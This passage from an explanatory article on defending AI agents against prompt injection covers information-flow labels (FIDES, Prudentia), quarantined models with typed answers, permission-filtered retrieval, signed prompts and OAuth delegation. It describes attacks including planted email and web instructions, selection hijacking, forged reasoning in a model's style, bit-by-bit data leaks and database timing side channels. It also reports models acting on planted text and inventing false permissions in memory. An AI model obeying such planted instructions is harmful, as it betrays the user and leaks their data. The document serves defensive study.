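send_message(to="Priya", message=#query_llm_0)
```

An agent running the basic loop could do both jobs, but the policy would block its `send_message` call because the agent would already have read the emails. With variables, a planted instruction can't add a call or change the recipient, but it can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one. A policy that required the message itself to be trusted would prevent this, but it would also block both jobs.

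### When the next step depends on the text

In both examples, the model can choose every call before it knows what the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent. Let $[\![t]\!](d)$ be the set of sequences of tool calls, each ending with a response to the user, that complete task $t$ when the tools' data is $d$. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

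$$\bigcap_{d} [\![t]\!](d) \neq \varnothing$$

In a data-dependent task, no single sequence works for all data. Suppose Alex asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The main model has to learn whether there is a request, but nothing else. FIDES lets it ask for an answer that fits a schema, a fixed description of the permitted output:

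```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Is there a meeting request?", input=#read_emails_0, output=bool)
inspect(#query_llm_0)
query_llm(prompt="Extract the event details", input=#read_emails_0, output=event_details)
set_event(#query_llm_1)
```

The `inspect` call adds one untrusted value, either true or false, to the main model's context. Neither value can contain an instruction, so a company can reasonably let `set_event` run after that. The meeting details go from the quarantined model to the calendar without entering the main model's context.

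A request to do everything on an emailed to-do list is much harder, because the main model needs to know what the jobs are, and each job is an instruction. A job added by an outsider looks just like the others, and Alex asked for all of them to be done. A designer could give the quarantined model a menu of permitted jobs, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email, and show the main model only which ones it picked. But this covers only the jobs the designer thought of, and an outsider can still request any job on the menu. Without a menu, the main model must read the list, and someone must approve each consequential call or vouch for the list.

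How often an agent's choice of actions must depend on untrusted data varies with the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this should be very rare for an email and calendar assistant. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 user tasks by hand, and their results partly support this view. Only 5 per cent of the office tasks were data-dependent, but about 43 per cent of the Slack tasks and 44 per cent of the banking tasks were. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

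### How much a short answer can carry

FIDES records the type of an answer in its label and orders types by how much information they can hold:

$$\text{bool} \sqsubseteq \text{enum} \sqsubseteq \text{string}$$

An answer with $m$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 m$ bits, so a Boolean carries at most 1 bit, and an enum (a choice from a fixed list) with four options carries at most 2. A policy can therefore allow an untrusted Boolean where it would block an untrusted string.

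The information allowed under these limits adds up over a task. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry 20 bits, enough to select among $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ options, and 27 answers can specify any eight-digit account number. Approving each answer separately doesn't prevent this, so a long task also needs a limit on total bits.

In practice an attacker would usually have less control than that, because the main model chooses the questions without having read the attacker's text. But the number of bits limits only how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how bad they are, so even one bit can be enough to do serious damage. For example, if the question is whether an invoice matches an order, and a yes releases the payment, an attacker who can cause a false yes can steal the money.

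Short answers can also leak secrets through implicit flows. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent's plan sends out a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Labels that track only data flow don't catch this leak.

### Restricted answers in shops, calendars and web pages

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents around such answers. They let only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed list pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one:

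- In the shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each product review separately and gives it two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent uses the median scores, which a single malicious review can barely move if there are many others.
- In the calendar agent, the quarantined model turns an email thread into a list of time slots. The privileged model compares these with the user's private calendar, and another model, which hasn't seen the thread, writes the reply.
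- In the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model turns a bug report into a category and a list of file and line numbers. Another model proposes three repair plans from these. A judge that has read the report picks one, but returns only its number.

None of the planted instructions worked against the three protected agents. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, since an attacker could encode text as a long series of numbers for the privileged model to decode. Their threat model excludes attacks that merely mislead the agent with false information. An attacker could still point the bug-fixing agent to the wrong file, or get the judge to pick the worst of the three plans.

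Web agents face a further difficulty, because a page mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers, and the agent has to see the page to use it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replace the strangers' text with placeholders such as "user comment". The agent can ask a quarantined model about any placeholder and chooses whether the answer will be a Boolean, a number, a date or an item from a fixed list.

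They tested this on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents completed about as many tasks as without protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the attacks in a strengthened version of WASP succeeded. WASP is a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated GitLab and Reddit pages.

The approach did less well on a working copy of GitLab, a site for managing code, because some tasks needed free text. For example, an agent can't describe a requested new feature using only numbers and fixed choices. The researchers made these tasks possible by letting the quarantined model return text once the user had approved it.

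The quarantined model can still give a wrong answer of the right type. Nikolić and colleagues describe an attack called selection hijacking, which targets an agent that has to find one issue or repository among several. The attacker writes an entry that makes the quarantined model answer "yes, this is the one", and the agent acts on the wrong item. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

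The protection also relies on someone marking the untrusted parts of each page correctly, because any untrusted text left unmarked goes directly to the agent. When a model inferred these parts from the page's structure, the untrusted groups of elements it missed made up 8.5 per cent of the groups compared on GitLab and 5.8 per cent on Booking.com. It missed none on Reddit.

### FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025

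Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1. With GPT-4o and no policies, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. FIDES still needs policies because without them the model can inspect untrusted text and then act on it. With policies, they counted no successful attacks against either agent. That count excludes a few cases that AgentDojo scored as successes, including some in which planted text changed what the agent wrote but not what it did, which could still mislead a user.

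The policies made it harder to complete tasks. These are GPT-4o's completion rates when there was no attack:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average across the four environments, FIDES recovered about 8 of the 42 percentage points that the ordinary agent lost when it had to obey the policies. With o1, its lead over that agent grew to 16 points. Travel was the exception with GPT-4o, which struggled with FIDES's variables there. The policies also hardly affected the ordinary agent on travel tasks, because many travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as they reveal nothing private. With o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks.

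Many of the failures were intended, such as refusing to schedule a payment after reading a file. In others, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or called a tool it didn't need. One success was partly luck. A user asked for a password change if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent chose a large payment without inspecting the hidden subject lines, so its context was still trusted and the policy allowed the change. Reading the payment's subject line might have shown that it was innocent, but would have blocked the password change.

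Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels fit the test unusually well. They also left out schema-limited answers, because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. These results are therefore evidence for variables and the quarantined model, but not for the one-bit answers described above.

### Prudentia: planning around the policies

FIDES doesn't give its main model the policies, so the model may inspect a variable unnecessarily and then be unable to act. Prudentia, a modified version that Kolluri and colleagues published in February 2026, gives the model the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. Before revealing hidden text, the model is supposed to write a short plan explaining why it needs the text and which calls will follow.

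The model can then ask the user to endorse the text, which keeps the context trusted, or read the text without asking and accept the restrictions. For the email with ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. If Alex only wants to know what the email says, no consequential call will follow, so the assistant can read it without asking.

Kolluri and colleagues measure how much an agent depends on its user, or in their terms on a human in the loop (HITL). Let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of times the agent needs a person's permission in its run $\tau_i$ of task $i$. Let $S$ be the set of tasks it completes, out of $n$. Then

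$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i \in S} v(\tau_i) \qquad\qquad \text{TCR@}k = \frac{|\{i \in S : v(\tau_i) \le k\}|}{n}$$

TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without any help, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes when it can ask as often as it likes. The table gives results on AgentDojo, with no attacks, for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call, then FIDES, then Prudentia:

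| Model | HITL load | TCR@0 | TCR@∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 / 7.8 / 23.8 | 28.0% / 50.3% / 42.5% | 72.2% / 56.3% / 61.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 / 18.8 / 16.4 | 24.3% / 50.1% / 59.1% | 62.5% / 64.3% / 69.8% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 / 36.8 / 19.2 | 32.8% / 53.2% / 59.4% | 70.1% / 75.7% / 73.2% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 / 41.3 / 7.3 | 35.1% / 57.1% / 72.7% | 72.3% / 78.9% / 80.0% |

The paper's main claims are that Prudentia needs up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES and raises the share of tasks completed without any by up to 9 percentage points. The first figure comes from o4-mini and the second from o3-mini. With GPT-5, whose results are in an appendix, Prudentia needed 5.7 times fewer interventions and the gain was 15.6 points. GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES on both measures. Planning around policies seems to need a strong reasoning model.

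Unlike TCR@0, HITL load can make an agent that fails often look independent, because it counts only completed tasks. FIDES with GPT-4o has one of the lowest loads in the table, but it completed 56.3 per cent of tasks even with unlimited help.

With all four models tested, Prudentia blocked every attack in WASP and never asked for permission. Attackers diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the user's tasks in WASP are only posting a comment or upvoting a post, so Prudentia never had to read untrusted text. FIDES achieved similar results.

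A low number of interventions doesn't always mean low risk. In one run that Kolluri and colleagues describe, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia plans no consequential calls, so it reads the calendar entries and an email without asking for endorsement, then gives the user the link. A planted instruction in a calendar entry could have led it to show a different link. Prudentia relies on FIDES's policies, which treat replies to the user as harmless by default. Willison warned in 2023 that links and images in an assistant's replies could carry private data to an attacker.

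### Are the lost tasks a fair measure of cost?

Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, GPT-4o completed 84 per cent of tasks as an ordinary agent and 50 per cent with FIDES and its policies. Kolluri and colleagues object to this kind of comparison because it compares a protected agent's TCR@0 with an unprotected agent's TCR@∞. They argue that, in practice, a careful user would have to approve the unprotected agent's consequential actions. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code runs read-only tools automatically but asks for approval before running others.

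The result reverses when neither agent is allowed any help. With o3-mini, the agent that always asks completed 24.3 per cent of tasks without help. Labels and policies raised this to 35.5 per cent only because the agent no longer had to ask about calls that satisfied the policy; its behaviour did not change.

This is a good reply for products that ask for approval before each consequential action. It is weaker for an agent that runs unattended, because such an agent does finish more tasks without these controls, though it risks obeying an attacker. People also review actions to catch the model's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control can replace human review only as a defence against attacks, so if Alex wants to check every change of payee anyway, Prudentia saves no work there.

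Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, an average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 US cents, roughly four to ten times as much as with the basic labelled loop. The researchers had not tried to reduce this cost. A few cents is little compared with a minute of Alex's time, but it could matter to a company that runs millions of tasks.

### What can a user judge when endorsing an email?

All these measurements assume that the user approves what is harmless and stops what isn't. Willison expected people to develop "dialog fatigue" and click OK as fast as possible. Asking once instead of ten times should help, but the one question is harder to answer. An approval request for a single call can show Alex the recipient and the message, while an endorsement request shows an email and Alex has to work out what the assistant might do after reading it.

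Alex can check whether the ten jobs need doing. But the model may read text that Alex can't see, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in tiny white type. Approving individual calls has a similar weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that if an attacker gets the agent to encode private data in an outgoing message as non-printing characters, even a vigilant user could miss it.

In Prudentia, fixed policy checks decide when a call needs permission, so an attacker can't persuade the model to skip the request. The attacker may still influence what the request shows. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of these requests to future work, but suggest displaying the data's labels and origin.

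A narrower request would be easier to judge. In the GitLab experiment, the user approved only the text that the quarantined model extracted to answer one question. For the to-do list, Alex could approve ten extracted lines instead of a whole email with its quoted replies and hidden text. If the program displayed those lines exactly as the main model would receive them, Alex would at least be judging the right text.

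Even then, Alex might approve a job mainly because Priya seems to have asked for it. If the outsider wrote the email in her name, Alex may not notice, even after reading the ten lines carefully.

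## Does checking who is asking stop text that pretends to be someone else?

Priya's name at the bottom of an email might persuade Alex or the model, but it needn't affect the access decision, because the program that runs the assistant can take the requester's identity from an authenticated session. When Priya logs in to the company's chat system, the server ties the session to her account and attaches that account's identifier to every message she sends.

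Let $u$ be the principal from the session, $a$ the action and $r$ the resource. The program allows a call only if $\text{permit}(u, a, r)$ is true. The model chooses $a$ and $r$ after reading the message, so the text can influence them, but it can't influence $u$. The outsider has no right to read the sales figures, so $\text{permit}(\text{outsider}, \text{read}, \text{sales figures})$ is false whatever the outsider writes. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) applies this principle to document search. A gate in the retrieval path checks roles and relationships against a policy written by an accountable authority, and never reads the text of the request.

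This argument is correct, so writing text in Priya's name doesn't give it any of her rights. But $u$ identifies only whose session it is, and the model may be following someone else's instructions in that session.

### Four requests and the account behind each

| What happens | Principal that the program checks | Does the check deny the request? | What else would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider in a shared chat channel claims to be Priya and asks for the sales figures | the outsider | yes | nothing else needed |
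| A document that Alex's assistant reads tells it to send the figures to an outsider | Alex | no | integrity labels, or a rule that recipients must come from Alex's request |
| An outsider's email starts a workflow that runs under Alex's account | Alex | no | limiting the run to what the sender may do |
| A thief asks for the figures from Priya's real account | Priya | no | a fresh login, or approval by a second person |

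In the shared channel, the program must check the account behind each message. If it joins under one account of its own and gives the model a transcript with display names, the outsider can pretend to be someone else just by changing their display name.

Checking the requester is also not enough when other people can see the answer. Priya has the right to see the figures, but if she asks for them in a channel that Marco reads, the answer will reach him too. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, addresses this problem for agents that remember facts from many conversations. Each fact carries the set $A$ of people who were present when the agent learned it. The fact may enter the model's context only if everyone in the set $V$ of current viewers is also in $A$ ($V \subseteq A$), unless the owner has explicitly widened access. If the program can't identify a viewer, it admits only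 public facts.

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 generated conversation histories. With the rule, no forbidden fact entered any of 200,000 contexts, whereas retrieval by relevance alone put forbidden facts into 82 per cent of its contexts. The agent also found more of what it was allowed to use, because other people's facts no longer took up the limited space.

The check doesn't stop the document's instruction because the model makes the request in Alex's session, not under the identity of the document's author.

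An access check can also test the wrong person's rights when a workflow starts automatically. Suppose Alex sets up an agent that runs under Alex's account and starts whenever an email reaches the company's invoice address. If an outsider emails that address, the payment system checks Alex's rights, even though the outsider started the run. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes a related gap in systems that several organisations or departments share, where agents call tools with their own credentials instead of the end user's.

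If a thief has taken over Priya's account, the program receives what it would receive from Priya. Requiring a fresh login stops a thief who has stolen only an open session, but not one who also has her password and phone. Narrow rights at least limit the damage. The thief can get the sales figures but can't change a payee, because Priya can't either.

### Filtering a search by the requester's rights

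Many agents find documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection and adds the closest matches to the model's context. The search ranks passages by relevance without checking whether the user is allowed to read them. If Marco asks how sales went last quarter, the best match could be a file he isn't allowed to read.

Arceo and Narsing therefore add a condition to the search. For a query $q$ from user $u$, it may return only

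$$\{\, d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ P(u, d) = \text{permit} \,\}$$

Here $D$ is the collection, $\theta$ is the minimum relevance and $P$ is the access policy. An attacker's text can change $q$, and therefore what counts as relevant, but it can't change $u$.

Arceo and Narsing tested the permission condition on 300 synthetic documents belonging to three departments. In 90 queries, an attacker tried to get another department's documents, sometimes by claiming a role. Without the condition, 72 of the 90 queries succeeded when the user's client software ran the agent loop, and 56 succeeded when the server ran it. With the condition, none succeeded in either arrangement. They still recommend running the loop on the server, because a compromised client could bypass the condition.

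A working filter should score zero here. The experiment doesn't test authentication, because a mock login service supplied the identities. The results without the filter are more informative. Even queries with no trick in them retrieved another department's text in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts.

A program can apply the permission condition during the search or afterwards. Filtering afterwards can keep forbidden text from the model, but it misses more permitted text as the collection grows. In Arceo and Narsing's test, the program fetched five times as many passages as it needed, then discarded the forbidden ones. In a collection of 100 passages, it found every relevant passage that the user could read. With 1,000 it found 10 per cent, and with 50,000 only 0.2 per cent, because other departments' passages had filled the list before the filter ran. Databases that apply the condition during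 the search avoid this loss.

Filtering late also exposes more text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites an experiment by Namboothiri in which fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 per cent of basic queries. Here, "exposed" probably means that the search handled the text before the filter ran, since a correct filter would have removed it before it reached the model. But filters can have bugs. In a simulation of such bugs, *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) found leaks in 0.2 per cent of 1,000 queries when the application did the filtering, and none when the database filtered each row.

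Even a database's own filter can leak. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, studied PostgreSQL, a widely used database that can attach an access policy to each row. To save time, PostgreSQL sometimes finds the rows that match a query before it applies the policy. If $Q$ is the query, $T$ the table and $P$ the policy, the total time is roughly

$$\text{time}(Q, T) + \text{time}(P, Q(T))$$

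The second term grows with the number of matching rows, including rows the user can't see. Marco could ask for sales between 0 and 500,000 and get an empty answer either way, but the answer would take slightly longer if a hidden row matched. He could find a single whole number below a million in about 20 steps by halving the range each time, repeating each query a few times to reduce noise. He could then reconstruct entire rows by adding conditions on other columns.

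Espiritu and Cash also recovered hidden text from the search systems Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, where a document's relevance score depends on statistics from the whole collection. They conclude that filtering results after the query is fundamentally flawed when users can write detailed queries. An agent that accepts only a plain question and passes on a few results should reveal much less to an attacker, unless it also lets users run database queries.

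The program should also apply permissions before it asks a clarifying question. If Marco asks about "the merger" and the assistant offers him a choice of two confidential project names, it has revealed both. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore places the check outside the model, before the query runs and before the user sees any possible matches.

### An index that remembers text but not permissions

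To make documents searchable, a program usually reads them all in advance, splits them into passages and stores each passage with a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program often runs under a service account (an account for software) that can read every file. If it saves the passages without their access lists, the index contains the sales figures but not the fact that only Alex and Priya may read them. Marco can then find the figures through search without opening the file, so the file's access list doesn't stop him.

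A cache can leak in the same way. Suppose the program saves each answer under the text of its question to avoid computing it again. Alex asks for last quarter's sales and gets an answer. When Marco asks the same question, the program returns Alex's answer without running a search, so it never applies the permission condition. Saving the answer together with its permitted readers would prevent this.

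The index needs its own permissions, and they have to stay up to date. Arceo and Narsing label each passage with its document's owner when the document enters the system. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) lists alternatives, including keeping a separate index for each access policy and transforming the vectors so that queries match only documents under the same policy. When someone removes a reader from the original file, the copied permissions become out of date unless the program updates them or checks the file again before using the passage.

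Deleting the text but keeping the vectors still leaves the content exposed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that attackers can recover approximate content from a vector, and that controls on the source text don't protect the vector.

Filtering the index limits the model to text that the requester is allowed to read, but permission rules can't easily stop the model from misusing that text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about systems that verify identity only before retrieval. In Alex's session, the sales figures and the outsider's instructions can both pass the filter.

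### The intersection of three sets of rights

The invoice workflow runs with Alex's rights, but the outsider who starts it has almost none. A safe rule for such agents has to satisfy three conditions:

- The requester can't use the agent to do something the requester may not do directly.
- The owner can't lend the agent a right that the owner doesn't have.
- The agent can't use a right that the task doesn't need.

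Let $Q$, $O$ and $T$ be the rights of the requester, the owner and the task, and let $E$ be the rights the agent may use. The conditions require $E \subseteq Q$, $E \subseteq O$ and $E \subseteq T$. The largest set that satisfies all of them is the intersection:

$$E = Q \cap O \cap T$$

Suppose Alex owns an assistant that answers questions about sales and suppliers. From the access matrix at the start, Alex's rights are

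$$O = \{\text{read figures, read payees, change payees, read mail, send mail}\}$$

where "mail" means Alex's own mailbox. The task needs only

$$T = \{\text{read figures, read payees}\}$$

The agent's authority then depends on who is asking:

| Requester | Requester's rights $Q$ | Agent's authority $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | same as $O$ | read figures, read payees |
| Priya | read figures, edit figures, write to Alex's mailbox | read figures |
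| Marco | read payees, write to Alex's mailbox | read payees |
| Outsider | write to Alex's mailbox | none |

Priya can edit the figures herself but not through Alex's assistant, because Alex can only read them. When Alex is the requester, $Q$ and $O$ are the same, so only the task limits the agent. The rule therefore gives little protection against a planted document in Alex's own session. It only removes rights the task doesn't need, such as `change payees`.

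Some published designs contain parts of this rule. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) requires an agent's permissions to be a strict subset of its user's, and refuses to register an agent that has all of its user's permissions. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, requires the system to know three separate things: the user's role, the authority the user has delegated and the agent's own permissions. The tool server also has to learn who the requester and owner are, which is one purpose of delegation tokens.

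The rule blocks some legitimate work, because many services need rights that their users lack. Applied to Tymshare's compiler, it would have protected the billing file but also stopped the compiler from recording statistics in a file that customers had no right to write to. Similarly, a company might want everyone to be able to ask whether it met its sales target, without letting everyone read the figures. If Marco asks, the intersection contains no right to read them, so the assistant can't answer.

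The company could instead give Marco the narrower right to call a tool that reads the figures under the tool's own account and returns only yes or no. This makes the exception explicit and limits what Marco can learn. But the tool is now a privileged deputy, and if Marco could choose the target, he could work out the figures by asking repeatedly.

Invoice processing needs a similar exception. A supplier has no right to read the payee records, so under the intersection rule, the supplier's email can't even start a lookup. The company could let the agent file invoices from any sender for review, then run the rest of the workflow only when an employee asks for it. A nightly report has no requester when it runs. It is reasonable to treat the person who scheduled it as the requester, as long as no outsider can trigger the run or change what it does.

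### Can the model tell who is speaking?

Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise a false claim of identity, so these rules may still be needed. Their earlier results showed that a model internally represents text written in a user's style as the user's, even when it is tagged as tool output. They also tested whether a model would mistake an attacker's text for its own reasoning.

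The researchers again used a web page with a planted request to upload a private file. Five of the six models complied in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts, and the sixth in 26 per cent. When the researchers added invented reasoning that imitated each model's own reasoning style, compliance rose to between 56 and 70 per cent for all six.

Style seems to have mattered more than the argument. In a related test with harmful chat requests, rewording the invented reasoning to remove its characteristic style, while keeping the same argument, reduced the success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. Absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones. Simple claims about the speaker also had an effect. Of the 212 ways of framing a planted request, 24 per cent stated that the user had written it. All of the top 5 per cent, ranked by how strongly the request registered as user text, came from this group.

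This matters for the instruction hierarchy, the ranking by role that training is meant to teach models. Ye and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which swapping instructions between roles often didn't change a model's output. In their own measurements, the later text appeared in the context, the less it registered as the developer's, and inserting the developer's tag made no difference.

The upload test used models from 2025, so newer ones may resist this particular forgery. The experiments also tested broad roles, such as user and tool, rather than individual people. Recognising Priya should be even harder, because a model receives a tag for each role but usually has only the text of an email to indicate whether Priya or someone imitating her wrote it.

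Models also make mistakes when the program supplies the requester's role. *ARBITER* (2025) puts role descriptions in the prompt and uses a language model to filter questions and answers. Liu and colleagues report that it decided correctly 85 per cent of the time over 389 queries. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter.

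The receiving system should therefore check important facts for itself. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) describes a fictional travel agent that treats forged tool results and messages from its own past as genuine. The remedy is for the booking system to look up the payment in its own database before it issues a ticket, so that convincing the agent that someone has paid is no longer enough to get one.

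### What a signature on a prompt proves

Several researchers have proposed signing prompts. A digital signature is a value computed from a text using a private key. A program with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. Copying Priya's name or writing style doesn't produce her signature.

In *Prompt Fencing* (2025), a gateway outside the model checks the signature on each part of a prompt and rejects the prompt if any signature is missing or invalid. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a short code to each prompt, and a program checks that code before the model reads the prompt. Ordinary software does both checks, so persuasive writing can't affect them.

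But an assistant has to read text from strangers, so the program can't discard everything that lacks a trusted signature. It has to mark some of that text as untrusted and pass it to the model, which may ignore the mark. The *Prompt Fencing* prototype relies on instructions to explain the marks to the model, and the paper doesn't test a model built to respect the marks.

Anthropic already signs text for a narrower purpose. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), its servers sign the blocks of reasoning that Claude models produce. If a developer later sends a block back, the servers can check that Claude produced it. This prevents an attacker from passing off a forged block as a signed one, but it doesn't cover a web page that merely sounds like a model's reasoning, because the page arrives as tool output, which needs no such signature.

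Other proposals use the protected prompt to control actions, which requires less of the model. *Encrypted Prompt* (2025) attaches the user's current permissions to the prompt. According to *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025), the server checks those permissions before it runs any action the model proposes. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) signs each prompt and records which earlier prompt it came from. When an agent writes a new prompt for a later step, that prompt may add restrictions but can't remove any. An injected instruction can't gain extra rights this way, but it can still use the rights that Alex's original prompt had. If Alex may send mail, the permission check alone won't stop the outsider from choosing the recipient.

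A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer is allowed to authorise the action. If Priya signs a message saying that Marco may change payees, the signature proves that she wrote it, but she has no right to grant that permission. If she signs an approval that she is entitled to give and withdraws it a week later, the old signature remains valid. The program has to check separately whether she could grant the permission, whether it covers this action and whether it is still in force.

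*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) shows how permissions can become wrong without an attacker. In the study, one model summarised an organisation's messages into a memory, including who had permission to do what, and a second model acted on that memory. In one case, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrowed the permission to lunches. A later entry in the purchasing system listed the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The first model added refreshments to the stored permission, although the entry had no authority to change it.

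When the memory updated step by step in a structured format, models created false permissions for up to 45.4 per cent of unauthorised requests. Once a false permission was in memory, the second model acted on it in 99 per cent of trials. Cerruti and colleagues tested several repairs, including a filter that keeps a stored permission only if its cited sources come from people authorised to grant permissions. The filter can remove a permission that cites the purchasing system, but one that cites only the approver's genuine message can pass even if its scope is wrong.

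### Why a trusted label needs an authenticated sender

Integrity labels address only one of the four cases in the table, the planted document, but a program can assign the right label only if it knows who wrote the text. Costa and colleagues note that a system could treat a sender's address as reliable if the mail server authenticates it with DMARC, a standard for detecting email sent from a forged address at a particular domain, such as the company's.

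DMARC checks the domain in the sender's address. It doesn't check the display name, and it doesn't show who was using the account. Suppose the company labels email from colleagues as trusted and allows `update_payee` only in a trusted context. The outcome depends on how the program decides that an email comes from Priya:

| Evidence that Priya sent the email | What the attacker does | Label | Is `update_payee` allowed? |
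|---|---|---|---|
| display name | sets the display name to Priya's | trusted | yes |
| sender's address, unchecked | forges Priya's address | trusted | yes |
| sender's address, with DMARC | forges Priya's address | untrusted | no |
| sender's address, with DMARC | takes over Priya's account | trusted | yes |

Because the forged email has a false label, the context stays trusted after the assistant reads it, and so does any summary the assistant saves for later. The policy engine works as designed, but its input is wrong.

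Confidentiality labels also depend on identifying people correctly. Permitted flow lets the assistant send the figures to Priya because she is one of their permitted readers. If the program matches people by display name and attaches the outsider's address to "Priya", the check passes and the outsider gets the figures. Liu likewise assumes that email and chat services identify people correctly, and doesn't defend against forged identities from those services.

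Authentication is still useful when the company doesn't trust the contents of a colleague's email. The program can label Priya's authenticated address as trusted and the body of her email as untrusted. If Alex then asks the assistant to reply to her, the assistant can use that address without letting the body determine a recipient or a payee. If Priya forwards an outsider's email in good faith, the outsider's words stay untrusted even though she sent them.

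## How is a user's authority passed to an agent, and from one agent to another?

An agent should have only the rights that its requester, its owner and its task share, so the payment system has to identify both the requester and the agent from the credential that the assistant presents. Alex could give the assistant a password or an open session, or the company could create a separate account for it. The company's login service could also issue a token, a signed record that names both Alex and the assistant, for the assistant to attach to its requests.

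Suppose the assistant changes a supplier's account number. The payment system's log depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Log entry | What the entry leaves out | How to stop the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's login | Alex changed the payee | that an agent did it | change Alex's password and end open sessions |
| The assistant's own account | the assistant changed the payee | whom it was working for | disable the account for everyone who uses it |
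| Token that names both | the assistant changed the payee for Alex | what led the assistant to do it | withdraw Alex's grant to the assistant |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, finds that logs often don't show whether a call came from an agent or its user. Fisher (2026) objects to shared logins for the same reason in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊*, a Japanese article about the post, this can cause legal and privacy problems in areas such as payments and medical records.

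If the assistant has its own account, it can record whom it was working for, but the payment system can't verify that record. The system also checks the assistant's rights instead of the requester's, so a shared assistant can become a confused deputy.

The contents of a token that names both might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.alexco.example",
  "sub": "alex",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-assistant" },
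  "aud": "https://payees.alexco.example",
  "scope": "payees:read",
  "exp": 1790848800
}
```

The `sub` (subject) field names the person whose authority the token carries, and `act` (actor) names the agent using it. The other fields give the issuer, the service the token is for, the permission and the expiry time, here 10:00 UTC on 1 October 2026.

None of the three log entries mentions the outsider whose email led to the change. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a NIST project also track where an agent's prompts and data came from. Tokens don't help when an agent clicks through a website in Alex's own browser, because the site can hardly tell the agent's clicks from Alex's.

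### From consent to a token

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without giving it a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for agents' access to tool servers. Under the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), Alex's assistant would get access to the company's payee server like this:

1. The assistant's program calls the payee server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply points to the login service, which OAuth calls the authorization server. The reply should also list the permissions needed, known as scopes.
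2. The program identifies itself to the authorization server. The specification recommends using a web address as the identifier, with the program's details published there.
3. The program opens Alex's browser at the authorization server. The request includes the scopes, the payee server's address and a hash of a secret that the program has just generated.
4. Alex logs in and consents. The assistant never sees the password.
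5. The authorization server sends the browser back to the program with a code. The program exchanges the code for a token, using the original secret to prove that it started the request. Someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.
6. The program attaches the token to every call. The payee server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, was issued for this server and has the necessary scope.

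Scopes are often broad. A scope such as `payees:write` could cover any change to any payee. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that Fisher's post mentions, allows more detailed grants.

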